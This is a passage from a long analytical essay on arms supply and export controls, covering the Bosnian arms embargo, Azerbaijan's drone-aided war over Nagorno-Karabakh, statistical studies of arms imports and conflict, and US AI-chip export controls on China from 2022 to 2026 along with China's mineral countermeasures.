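| Vreme (inherited stock) | just over 300 | not given | 1,650 | not given |
| The Moscow Times | 330 | 40 | 800 | 400 |
| Los Angeles Times, August 1995 | 450 | 45 | 800 | 80 |

The artillery figures probably vary so much because some counts include mortars and others don't. By the Moscow Times's count, the government had 110,000 soldiers and the Serbs had 80,000. The Serbs were short of infantry but had plenty of artillery, which helps explain why they surrounded and shelled towns instead of storming them.

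### The right of self-defence

Bosnia argued that the embargo took away a right that the UN Charter protects. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence" of a member under armed attack, until the Security Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace. Bosnia was under attack, the Council had not stopped it, and the right was of little use to an army that could not lawfully buy anti-tank weapons.

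Defenders of the embargo replied that the Council had taken measures, that the embargo was one of them, and that members must obey such decisions. The dispute was over whether "measures necessary" means whatever the Council chooses to do or only measures that work. No court settled the question. Bosnia raised it at the International Court of Justice in 1993, but the court held that it had no power to rule on the embargo because Bosnia had sued under the Genocide Convention. Elihu Lauterpacht, the judge Bosnia had appointed for the case, suggested in a separate opinion that the Council could not require states to assist genocide, even unwittingly.

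In June 1993 a draft Security Council resolution to exempt Bosnia from the arms embargo won six of the nine votes it needed. Nine members abstained, including Britain, France and Russia, and none voted against it. By July 1995 ministers from a group of Muslim countries had declared that they no longer considered the embargo on Bosnia valid. This is clearer evidence of lost legitimacy than anything in the nuclear case, because governments announced that they would disregard a binding rule and gave its unfairness as their reason. In a 1999 report on the Srebrenica massacre, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan concluded that the embargo had frozen the military balance in the Serbs' favour and in effect deprived Bosnia of its right to defend itself. He did not think the Council had necessarily been wrong to impose it in 1991, before Bosnia was a UN member, but he argued that the UN had some duty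 to protect Bosnia after denying it weapons.

### "Lift and strike"

In May 1993 the Clinton administration proposed to lift the arms embargo for the Bosnian government alone and to bomb Serb forces if they attacked while the weapons were arriving. Tanks and guns take months to deliver and learn to use, and the bombing was meant to counter a preventive attack during that time.

Britain and France refused. Both had soldiers in Bosnia escorting aid convoys, in small, lightly armed groups that the Serbs could easily seize. They thought Russia might arm the Serbs in return, the aid effort would collapse, and more weapons would mean more deaths. Douglas Hurd, the British foreign secretary, said the policy would create a "level killing field".

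Events supported some of these fears. Serb forces took more than 300 peacekeepers hostage in response to NATO air strikes in May 1995, though this is little evidence of what arms deliveries alone would have provoked. The humanitarian case for the existing policy collapsed in July, when Serb forces overran Srebrenica, an enclave under UN protection, and killed about 8,000 men and boys. The US Congress then voted to end American participation in the embargo, and President Clinton vetoed the bill.

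### Weapons through Croatia

Weapons got past the embargo throughout the war. In April 1994 Croatia's president asked American diplomats whether Washington would object if Iranian weapons passed through his country to Bosnia. The American ambassador answered, on orders, that he had no instructions, and the Croatians took this as consent. Croatia let the shipments through and kept a share. Most of the cargo was rifles, ammunition, mortars and anti-tank rockets, which are much easier to smuggle than tanks.

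The supplies strengthened the Bosnian army but did not make it equal to the Serb forces. By August 1995, the Los Angeles Times reported, the government could arm all its soldiers, which it could not do a year earlier, and a reopened factory at Travnik was making rockets. It still had only a tenth as many tanks as the Serbs. The embargo had also let Iran become an important arms supplier to a European government, which few of the embargo's supporters would have wanted.

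The military balance shifted within a few weeks in the late summer of 1995, and covert weapons were only part of the reason. Croatia had rebuilt its army despite the embargo. In early August it overran most of the Serb-held land in Croatia in four days, then advanced into western Bosnia alongside Bosnian forces. NATO bombed the Bosnian Serbs from 30 August. According to Vreme, the bombing paralysed their communications but did not break their chain of command. Serbia, itself under sanctions, had been restricting its support for the Bosnian Serbs since 1994. The Bosnian Serbs' share of Bosnia fell from about 70 per cent to about half, close to the 49 per cent they received at Dayton, Ohio, in November.

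The UN Security Council (1995) then ended the embargo in stages. The full embargo stayed in place for the first 90 days, and the ban on heavy weapons, mines and military aircraft continued for another 90. The Dayton agreement also led to fixed ratios for heavy weapons. Yugoslavia, by then only Serbia and Montenegro, could hold five for every two held by Croatia and two by Bosnia. Within Bosnia, the Bosniak and Croat federation could hold twice as many as the Serbs. The negotiators thus set the balance of arms they wanted instead of treating the parties identically.

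Arming Bosnia in 1992 might not have brought the same settlement three years sooner. The Serbs did reject several peace plans while they were ahead and accept one soon after they fell behind, as one would expect if selective advantage makes a party demand more. But they had seized most of their territory in the first months of the war, before foreign weapons could have made much difference, and in 1995 they faced NATO's aircraft and a Croatian army as well as better-armed Bosnians. Exempting Bosnia from the embargo would not have supplied the aircraft or the Croatian army. The safest claim is that the embargo prolonged an advantage that the JNA had created.

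### How Azerbaijan overtook Armenia

Nagorno-Karabakh is a region that other states recognise as part of Azerbaijan and that had a mostly Armenian population. Armenians and Azerbaijanis fought over it from 1988 to 1994. According to the Armenian magazine EVN Report, Azerbaijan inherited 436 Soviet tanks and Armenia 77. Armenia still won, and its side held Karabakh and much of the surrounding land for about the next 25 years. An inherited lead in tanks helped the Bosnian Serbs but did little for Azerbaijan, which had no trained army to use them.

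Oil and gas revenue then allowed Azerbaijan to outspend Armenia on its military. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) note that the two countries had nearly equal military budgets in 2000, at $141 million for Azerbaijan and $152 million for Armenia. By 2020 Azerbaijan was spending more than three times as much as Armenia. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks the arms trade, estimates that Azerbaijan's arms imports in 2011–20 were 8.2 times Armenia's by volume.

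In 1992 the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which mediated the conflict, had asked its members not to supply arms to forces fighting in the Karabakh area, but this embargo was voluntary and did not cover sales to the two countries as a whole. Russia, one of the three lead mediators, provided 94 per cent of Armenia's major weapons and 60 per cent of Azerbaijan's. It often gave Armenia a discount and usually charged Azerbaijan full price. The suppliers also contributed to a local arms race. Russia sent Armenia Iskander ballistic missiles in 2016, and Israel sold Azerbaijan a similar type two years later.

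Most of Azerbaijan's unmanned weapons came from Israel. Calcara and colleagues list 36 Israeli surveillance drones and about 240 loitering munitions, small unmanned aircraft that circle an area until they find a target and then dive into it. The best-known of these munitions is the Harop, which Azerbaijan had owned since about 2015. Turkey supplied the Bayraktar TB2, a larger drone that drops guided bombs and returns to base. SIPRI counts at least five TB2s, and *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, cites reports that the sale was as late as June 2020. Turkey's drones drew most of the attention, but the country supplied only 2.9 per cent of Azerbaijan's arms imports over the decade.

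Armenia had small reconnaissance drones and a few loitering munitions of its own. Most of its air defences dated from the 1960s and 1970s. Some of the radars could not track small, slow aircraft, and many of the missiles could not reach the TB2's altitude. The batteries shared little data, so one that detected a drone often could not direct another to fire at it. *44 days over Nagorno-Karabakh*, a French military study, also faults Armenia's command and communications systems and its troops' lack of field experience.

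### What the drones did in the war

Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020. It had converted about sixty old Antonov biplanes to fly by remote control, and it sent some of them over the front as bait. When Armenian crews switched on their radars to track the biplanes, the signals gave away their positions, and loitering munitions and radar-seeking missiles struck the radars. Turkish jamming equipment blinded other radars. *The Second Nagorno-Karabakh War* (Rubin, 2020) suggests that this electronic warfare may have been the key to the campaign. With the air defences gone, the TB2s could bomb tanks and trucks or pass their coordinates to artillery.

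Calcara and colleagues report that Azerbaijan's drones destroyed about sixty air-defence systems, most of them short-range, in the opening phase, and that Armenia lost about a third of its tanks in the war. *Five key military takeaways from Azerbaijani-Armenian war*, a Yeni Şafak analysis written during the fighting, cites a count of some 175 losses, apparently of tanks. Armenia shot down 26 unmanned aircraft, including two TB2s. Many of these numbers come from counts of wrecks in photographs and videos. Because drones film what they hit, the counts probably overstate drones' share of the destruction relative to artillery's. An estimated 5,700 people died in six weeks.

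European Security & Defence (2021), a trade magazine, calls the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war the first modern war decided primarily by unmanned weapons. Calcara and colleagues disagree, pointing out that opponents had shot down some of the same drones in Libya and Syria, so the drones alone cannot explain Azerbaijan's success. The outcome differed in Nagorno-Karabakh because of Armenia's defences and the skills and support behind Azerbaijan's drones. The drones became less effective when Armenia fielded newer jammers and missiles late in the war, though CSIS says one of the jammers worked for only four days.

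Calcara and colleagues' best example is Shusha, the hilltop town whose fall ended the war. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines to reach it, then fought some 2,000 Armenian troops in the streets while fog kept the drones away. But drones had been cutting Armenian supply lines for weeks beforehand, as CSIS notes, and Calcara and colleagues accept that drones made Azerbaijan's other forces more effective. *The drone revolution?*, a later article, argues that dividing analysts into enthusiasts and sceptics, as they do, leaves little room for such a middle position.

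### Did drones make Azerbaijan readier to attack?

SIPRI says the imbalance in weapons "may have lowered the threshold" for Azerbaijan to choose force. Calcara and colleagues do not test this, since they study how drones performed in battle, not strategy. Even if their evidence is right, the drones could still have encouraged the attack, since a government can go to war because it overrates a weapon.

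The timing fits SIPRI's suggestion. Azerbaijan got its first Harops around 2015 and launched a four-day offensive in April 2016. It got its TB2s in the months before the 2020 war. But a government that had already decided to attack would also buy weapons first, so the drone purchases may have followed from the decision rather than prompted it. Azerbaijan's leaders had threatened force for years. In July 2020 a border clash killed an Azerbaijani general and crowds in Baku called for war. Azerbaijan began joint exercises with Turkey soon afterwards.

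Money was probably a more basic cause. Oil and gas paid for artillery, rockets and training as well as drones, and without the drones Azerbaijan would still have outspent Armenia by more than three to one. Turkey also gave Azerbaijan help it could not buy, in the form of electronic warfare units, expert advice and transport for Syrian fighters, and some sources say Turkish commanders oversaw the drone campaign. European Security & Defence argues that Turkey's stance also discouraged Russia from stepping in for Armenia. Russia had an easy excuse to stay out, because its defence treaty covered Armenia but not Karabakh.

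Diplomacy had returned no land to Azerbaijan in 26 years. Armenia still held the land it had won when it was the stronger side, but by 2020 it was no longer stronger. Azerbaijan was a dissatisfied state in Powell's sense. As the declining state, Armenia might have launched a preventive war, but it already held everything it wanted. It chose to keep what it had, and in 2019 its defence minister even warned of a "new war for new territories". With drones, Azerbaijan turned its wealth and Turkish help into quick gains at the front. Drones may also have determined when it attacked, but they do not explain why it wanted to. Even with them, Azerbaijan lost almost 2,900 soldiers.

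Armenia has since bought Indian artillery and air-defence missiles and French radars, as expected in a security dilemma. These purchases did not stop Azerbaijan from taking the rest of Karabakh in a day in September 2023. Nearly all of the region's more than 100,000 Armenians fled.

### When one seller refuses and others do not

The United States could have supplied armed drones long before Turkey did, but for years it sold them to very few countries. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement among exporting states, members normally refuse to sell any unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The American Reaper exceeds that limit. Washington turned down requests for armed drones from Jordan and the United Arab Emirates, among others, and Congress held up a Turkish request.

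Jordan and the Emirates bought armed drones from China, which does not belong to the agreement, and so did Iraq, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Nigeria. Turkey built its own, including the TB2, which carries about 150 kilograms. That is well below the limit, so Turkey could sell it widely even though it is a member. In 2016 the head of Turkish defence procurement thanked the United States for its refusals because they had forced Turkey to develop its own systems. He may have overstated their effect, since Turkey had started drone projects before the refusals. In 2020 the United States relaxed its reading of the limit for slower drones, partly to win back customers.

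Canada tried a narrower restriction, withholding only the Canadian-made camera that the TB2 used to aim its bombs. It suspended exports in October 2020 and confirmed that Azerbaijan had used the cameras in Karabakh. It then cancelled the exports the following April, after the war had ended. A Turkish company supplied a replacement.

The refusals still made buyers wait longer and left some with worse aircraft. Jordan, for example, was trying to sell its Chinese drones by 2019. But the United States also gave up the influence that comes with training crews and supplying spare parts. A refusal holds back a buyer only until another seller catches up, which took Turkey and China a few years with drones and may take much longer with advanced AI chips. Russia Matters notes that remotely operated weapons are spreading much faster than the defences designed to stop them. If so, a supplier that wants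 to limit the damage might do better to sell air defences to likely victims. Calcara and colleagues similarly recommend that a larger power give its ally air defences, jammers and skilled crews, which can rebalance a drone war.

### Arms imports and the outbreak of war in statistics

Two wars are too few to show whether arms supply generally makes war more likely. Statistical studies can compare many countries, but they all face the same problem as the Azerbaijani case. Governments buy weapons when they expect to fight, so arms imports and war could be correlated even if the imports had no effect.

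Pamp, Rudolph and colleagues tackle this problem for civil wars in *The build-up of coercive capacities* (2018), using data on 137 countries from 1949 to 2013. They count a conflict as starting when it causes at least 25 deaths in a year and has not broken out in the previous two years. They look at purchases of weapons that are useless in most civil wars, such as warships, anti-submarine weapons and air defences. Fear of rebels gives a government no reason to buy these weapons, but governments that buy them for other reasons, such as a rivalry at sea, tend to buy tanks and aircraft at the same time to keep their forces balanced. Pamp and colleagues therefore use the first kind of purchase to predict the second. They then test whether the predicted purchases of tanks and aircraft, which fear of rebellion should not have influenced, are associated with more civil wars.

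They find that arms imports raise the risk of a new conflict, by an amount that depends heavily on the country. Their hypothetical high-risk country is poor and unstable, has had a recent conflict, and excludes much of its population from power. Moving from no arms imports to the highest level in the data raises its estimated chance of a new conflict from 59 to 80 per cent. For a low-risk country resembling Denmark, the same change raises it from 0.09 to 0.6 per cent. They get similar results with a second method, which estimates the effects of imports on conflict and of conflict on imports together, and they also confirm that conflict increases imports considerably.

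The high-risk country already has a 59 per cent chance of conflict with no imports, so its politics matter more than its arsenal. The method also assumes that frigate purchases are not linked to civil war in any other way. That assumption could fail if a hostile neighbour gave a government reason to buy ships and also armed the rebels. Pamp and colleagues control for disputes with other states and find no separate link between such purchases and civil war, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

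The effect of arms imports also seems to depend on the kind of weapon. In *Arming for conflict, arming for peace?*, Mehltretter (2022) studied small arms imports in 146 countries between 1993 and 2014 and found that they either had no effect on the risk of civil conflict or lowered it. He argues that a state can also use rifles to police its territory and so prevent conflict, which is harder to do with tanks.

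Neither study would have settled the argument over lifting the embargo on Bosnia, because the war there had already begun. In *Military Technology and Human Loss in Intrastate Conflict*, Mehrl and Thurner (2020) argue that arms imports by governments make ongoing civil wars deadlier, but that the effect depends on how well armed the rebels are. Bosnia was unusual for a civil war because the rebels had far more tanks than the government. Atehortua Cardona, Thurner and Mehrl describe the existing evidence on wars between states, such as the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, as mixed. Some studies find that arms purchases trigger fighting, and others find that they inhibit it.

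## US export controls on AI chips and China's countermeasures, 2022–2026

Advanced AI chips are harder to replace than the armed drones that China and Turkey learned to make for themselves. The American company Nvidia dominates their design, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. Even TSMC relies on American machines (Liu, 2025, *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China*), which lets the US government restrict chips made entirely abroad.

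China has similar leverage through several minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. It produces 99 per cent of the world's raw gallium, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to US government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Each country has withheld goods that the other cannot quickly buy elsewhere.

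### Chips against minerals, 2022–2024

The chip controls began on 7 October 2022, when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses sensitive exports, issued rules on advanced computing chips, computers that contain them, and goods for supercomputers and chip factories (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). American officials argued that China's armed forces would otherwise use the chips to design weapons and speed up military decisions.

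The 2022 limit applied only to chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data with other chips quickly, so Nvidia soon made versions it could still sell to China, with slower connections but the same calculating speed. A year later BIS dropped the connection test and limited calculating power itself, using a measure called total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H100, on which developers trained many leading models of 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). The main threshold is 4,800 (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS further restricts exports of artificial intelligence and advanced chips to China*, 2025), though the controls also cover some slower chips.

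From November 2023 the controls also covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A subsidiary in Singapore or Dubai needed a licence if its parent was headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5* (2026).

China responded by restricting exports of gallium and germanium in August 2023 and of graphite later that year. On 2 December 2024, the United States tightened its chip rules again and blacklisted more Chinese companies. The next day, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) reports that the ban led to shortages and that some companies rerouted shipments through third countries. Chinese buyers were also getting restricted chips through third countries.

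### The AI Diffusion Rule and its three classes of country

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week in office, in January 2025. The rule extended chip licensing worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers.

The first class was the United States and 18 close allies, such as Japan and Germany, which could buy almost freely. The third was China, Russia and the other countries under an American arms embargo, which could buy nothing. The second was every other country, including Israel, Poland, Switzerland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Each of these countries could import chips totalling up to about 790 million TPP through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s, though small orders and specially approved data centres did not count towards the cap. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most capable closed models, the first American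 control of that kind.

Capping chip exports to second-tier countries made sense if those countries were passing chips on to China. But the cap also signaled to friendly governments that Washington did not fully trust them, and the rule did not say how they could move up a tier. The European Commission objected that the rule put some EU members in the first tier and others in the second. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, partly because giving dozens of countries second-tier status damaged relations with them. This was an easy criticism to make of a rule issued by the Biden administration, but it closely resembles India's complaint about its status under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

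### Rare earths and the truce of October 2025

China's most effective countermeasure was a response to US tariffs and was not directly related to chips. In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and aircraft. The requirement showed both governments how much American industry depended on Chinese supply.

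The next round did concern technology. On 30 September 2025 the United States extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* treats China's broad rare-earth controls of October 2025 as the response. The controls covered even goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths, although China had long condemned the United States for regulating foreign-made goods.

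Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October. The United States lowered its tariffs on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 per cent and paused the blacklist extension, and China paused its newest rare-earth controls, according to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025). China then suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026.

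The United States and China described the deal differently. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China had agreed to "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. But exporters still needed Chinese licences, and China kept its ban on supplying the American military. The Next Web reported that Chinese rare-earth exports in May 2026 were still about 50 per cent below their level before the restrictions. This kind of retaliation is hard to prove because a licensing office can slow shipments without announcing anything.

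### The offer of older chips

The US government denied China the best chips but several times allowed sales of weaker ones. Nvidia designed the H20, which has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,400, to comply with the 2023 limits. The Trump administration stopped sales of the chip to China in April 2025, then said in July that they could resume. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales. Chinese regulators asked whether the chip contained hidden controls and discouraged companies from buying it.

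In December 2025 Trump went further and offered China the H200, which has more memory than an H100 and the same processing performance, between six and seven times that of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect by replacing a presumption that export licences for such chips would be refused with case-by-case review. The rule limited shipments of a chip to China to half of what its maker sold for use in the United States, and required buyers to stop unauthorised customers from using the chips remotely.

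By May 2026 the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*, but The Next Web found that no chips had yet arrived. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders", according to Cyprus Mail's *Trump and Xi agreed that military AI decisions ‘should involve humans’* (2026). He attributed this to China's wish to develop its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind.

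Offering China the H200, a weaker chip than those it had been denied, produced little goodwill because China preferred to protect its own chipmakers. Orders may also have been low because many Chinese companies could rent newer chips abroad and did not need the H200. If so, orders should rise now that Washington has restricted renting.

### Renting and smuggling

A company in Shanghai can train a model on chips it does not possess by renting time on a data centre in Malaysia and sending its data over a network. For years this was broadly legal, because BIS had advised that a provider of computing power exports nothing to its customer and so falls outside the export rules.

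Overseas rental became one of China's main sources of computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reports a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rental would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips another 7 per cent. The forecast assumes the rules in force before November 2026. Both sources fall outside the chip licensing system that the United States had been tightening since 2022. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* cites industry estimates that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. That half could power several hundred thousand H100s if it ran only AI chips, but much of it runs ordinary servers.

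Smuggling is harder to measure because those who know its extent have reason to hide it. According to a US indictment recounted in Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026), smugglers used hairdryers to loosen the serial-number labels on real Nvidia servers, then stuck the labels on dummies. The dummies stayed behind for inspectors while the real servers went to China.

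The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power and says its business is lawful. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* mentions suspicions that a former Megaspeed executive helped divert $7.5 billion worth of chips, and cites unnamed sources who say 1.5 million chips were smuggled. If the two figures described the same chips, each would have cost $5,000, a fraction of the price of an advanced Nvidia processor. Either the figures refer to different things or at least one is wrong.

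In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them. Nvidia responded by designing less capable chips for the Chinese market, and in October 2023 the US extended the controls to cover several of them. China introduced export licensing for gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors, in August 2023, and banned their export to the United States in December 2024. In April 2025 the US began requiring licenses for Nvidia's H20, another chip designed for China, but said in July that it would allow sales to resume. China also imposed export controls on several rare earths in April 2025 and expanded them in October, then suspended the October measures for a year after a trade truce with the United States.

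### How the November 2026 rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, in mid-November. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November, though most reports give the 16th. The rule took effect on the 19th. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

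The most important part is a worldwide licence requirement for chips going to certain data centres. An exporter must ask how much computing power the data centre rents to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another embargoed country. If the total exceeds 12 million TPP (total processing performance), the exporter needs a licence. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit.

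That is a small amount by the standards of leading developers. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, on about 16,000 H100s. At the efficiency Meta reported, 758 H100s would have needed about four years to do the same work. A data centre below the limit can still run existing models for Chinese customers or train modest ones. The limit is also less than half of what a company could export without a licence as a small order under the AI Diffusion Rule, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

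Several provisions are meant to stop people from splitting or disguising demand. Sites that pool their work over a network count as one. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a customer from an unrestricted country counts toward the limit if it trains models for a Chinese company. If a data centre will not identify its customers, the law presumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

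One exemption lets data centres serve Chinese companies without limit if the computing power is used only for systems that recommend products, videos or posts, and exporters report it. Another lets Chinese companies keep renting computing power from data centres inside the United States. Both exemptions fit a policy meant to restrict AI training that the United States cannot observe better than one meant to restrict Chinese commerce in general.

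The rule also sorts destinations afresh.

| Destination | Is a licence needed? | How BIS decides |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with headquarters in China, wherever they are | Yes | Case by case for chips up to the H200; stronger chips are in practice out of reach |
| Data centres abroad that rent more than 12 million TPP to such companies | Yes | Case by case |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient is American-owned and the supplier reports the shipment | Case by case, taking account of the country's own export controls |
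| United Arab Emirates | Yes, except for pre-approved organisations | Approval is the presumption |
| Close allies such as Japan and Germany | Only if the data-centre test applies | As for other data centres |

BIS says the five newly listed countries present a higher-than-normal risk that chips will end up in China. When it reviews license applications, BIS considers how well each country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with the bureau, among other factors, according to ANI's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. The Diffusion Rule did not apply these criteria to countries in its middle tier.

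The UAE's better terms are harder to explain by the same criterion. It was in the middle tier in 2025, and American officials had worried about diversion there too. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) traces its treatment to changes BIS made in July 2026. The UAE has also promised very large investments in the United States, including in AI, which may have counted for more than its export controls. Singapore ranks lower even though it has been investigating Megaspeed since early 2025.

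The rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its classes, caps and licence for model weights. BIS had never enforced any of these, so their removal changes little in practice. Washington now restricts access to the models by other means.

BIS's authority to regulate renting at all is less clear. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to give it power over remote access. A data centre that loses its Chinese customers might therefore challenge the rule in court.

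The controls first affected chip factories, which must now presume that many logic chips made with processes about ten years old or newer are restricted AI chips, unless an approved designer certifies otherwise. TSMC has reportedly held back shipments to Chinese and other designers while it checks them. Such chips also go into phones and cars, so the rules can affect manufacturers that have no part in the dispute over frontier models.

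### The security case

The American case for export controls is that a developer with fewer chips trains weaker models or trains them later, and the United States does not want a rival's armed forces to have the strongest ones. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule's stated aim of making it harder for companies from the countries it targets to train advanced models on American chips. Officials are concerned about the use of such models for weapons, cyberattacks and intelligence. Bessent also argues that an American lead is the best defence against Chinese models that attackers already use.

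The strength of this case depends partly on how many Chinese companies would help the armed forces. The rule applies according to where a company is headquartered, so a Chinese hospital-software firm and a supplier of the Chinese army face the same limit. Defenders of the rule reply that the Chinese state can demand help from any company under its jurisdiction, and that a foreign data centre could not check a customer's ties to the army. The second point seems hard to answer. But the rule also gives Chinese companies no incentive to avoid military work, since avoiding it would not exempt them.

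Others doubt that denial will work for long. Trump himself, when announcing that he wanted only older chips to go to China, added that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves", as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports. Investors seemed to agree. On the day after the rule appeared, shares in the Chinese developer Z.AI fell by 6.8 per cent, while those of China's largest chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International, rose by as much as 9 per cent. These movements reflect investors' guesses about profits and are weak evidence of when Chinese chips will match Nvidia's. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong says, in the Bloomberg report that The Business Times republished, that China wants to stop relying on American technology within two or three years. Bessent's phrase "many years behind" implies that China will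 not meet that goal.

### Beijing's reply and the Shenzhen summit

On 17 November, the day after the rule came out, China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, the commerce ministry said that the rule broke understandings between the two leaders. It also said that China would take countermeasures "if the US persists", which left Beijing free to decide what persisting meant.

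A day later Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, something he had never done for another leader. Neither Trump's opening remarks at their meeting on the 19th nor China's account of it mentioned chips. Xi said the two countries should prevent escalation and manage the differences they could not yet settle.

Trump and Xi discussed AI, and Trump announced afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but neither said what these would be or when negotiators would write them. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes that promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

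The talks on AI began before the November rule. At a summit in Beijing in May, the two governments discussed how to keep criminals and terrorists from using the most powerful models. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they agreed in September on a channel for handling AI incidents. Unequal access may have helped bring China to these talks. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes a Chinese fear that American companies will build strong hacking tools, keep China from using them, and leave Chinese networks exposed. Bessent said in May that he doubted there would be any discussions if China were ahead.

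China made two mineral concessions with different end dates, so reports of when they end seem to conflict. One suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026. On 24 November, China extended that suspension until 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Without the extension, the ban would have resumed eight days after the chip rule took effect. The other concession paused China's newer rare-earth controls and, like the American tariff relief, runs until 10 January 2027.

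The dispute remains unsettled. The renewed suspension lasts only two months, compared with a year for the original. On 25 November the United States announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners, including 20 per cent on Chinese goods, and China again reserved the right to respond. Nvidia had meanwhile reinstated Huang with Trump's help.

### How the newly listed countries reacted

Singapore and Malaysia both responded to the licences by cooperating. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help American officials inspect companies there. He said that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Figures from 2025 show that Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales but used only 1 per cent of the chips. Wong also insisted that Singapore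 does not enforce other countries' export controls. CNA's *Singapore assessing impact of new US chip export controls* reports that Singapore's ministries are seeking what they call "trusted access" for local companies.

Malaysia has more to lose. The bank CIMB estimates that in the worst case the rule could cut its 2027 economic growth by 0.19 percentage points. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that Malaysia's second finance minister nevertheless said "We will comply".

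Both countries need American chips and have no other source of equal quality, so they would probably comply even with a rule they resented. Their compliance is therefore little evidence that they think this one is fair, and the exemption for American-owned companies gives them a reason to resent it. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* quotes an adviser to AI companies who expects the rule to hurt anyone who wants to own chips, including telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects. Firms that rent from an American provider will be less affected, so a rule against diversion to China also favours American cloud companies over their local competitors.

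### Spiral or restraint?

One reading of these four years is that export controls drive a spiral of retaliation, in which case replies would grow harsher and neither side would back down. Another is that the United States and China need each other too much to retaliate fully, in which case they would choose reversible measures and stop when the damage to themselves became serious.

| American step | Chinese reply | Delay | What became of the reply |
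|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Licences for gallium and germanium, August 2023 | Ten months | Still in force |
| Tighter chip limits, October 2023 | Licences for graphite | Three days | Still in force |
| More chip controls and blacklisting, 2 December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the US | One day | Suspended, now until 27 January 2027 |
| Tariffs, April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | Two days | Still in force |
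| Wider blacklist, 30 September 2025 | Broad rare-earth controls | Nine days | Paused, now until 10 January 2027 |
| Limits on remote access, November 2026 | Threat of countermeasures | One day | China renewed the mineral suspension a week later |

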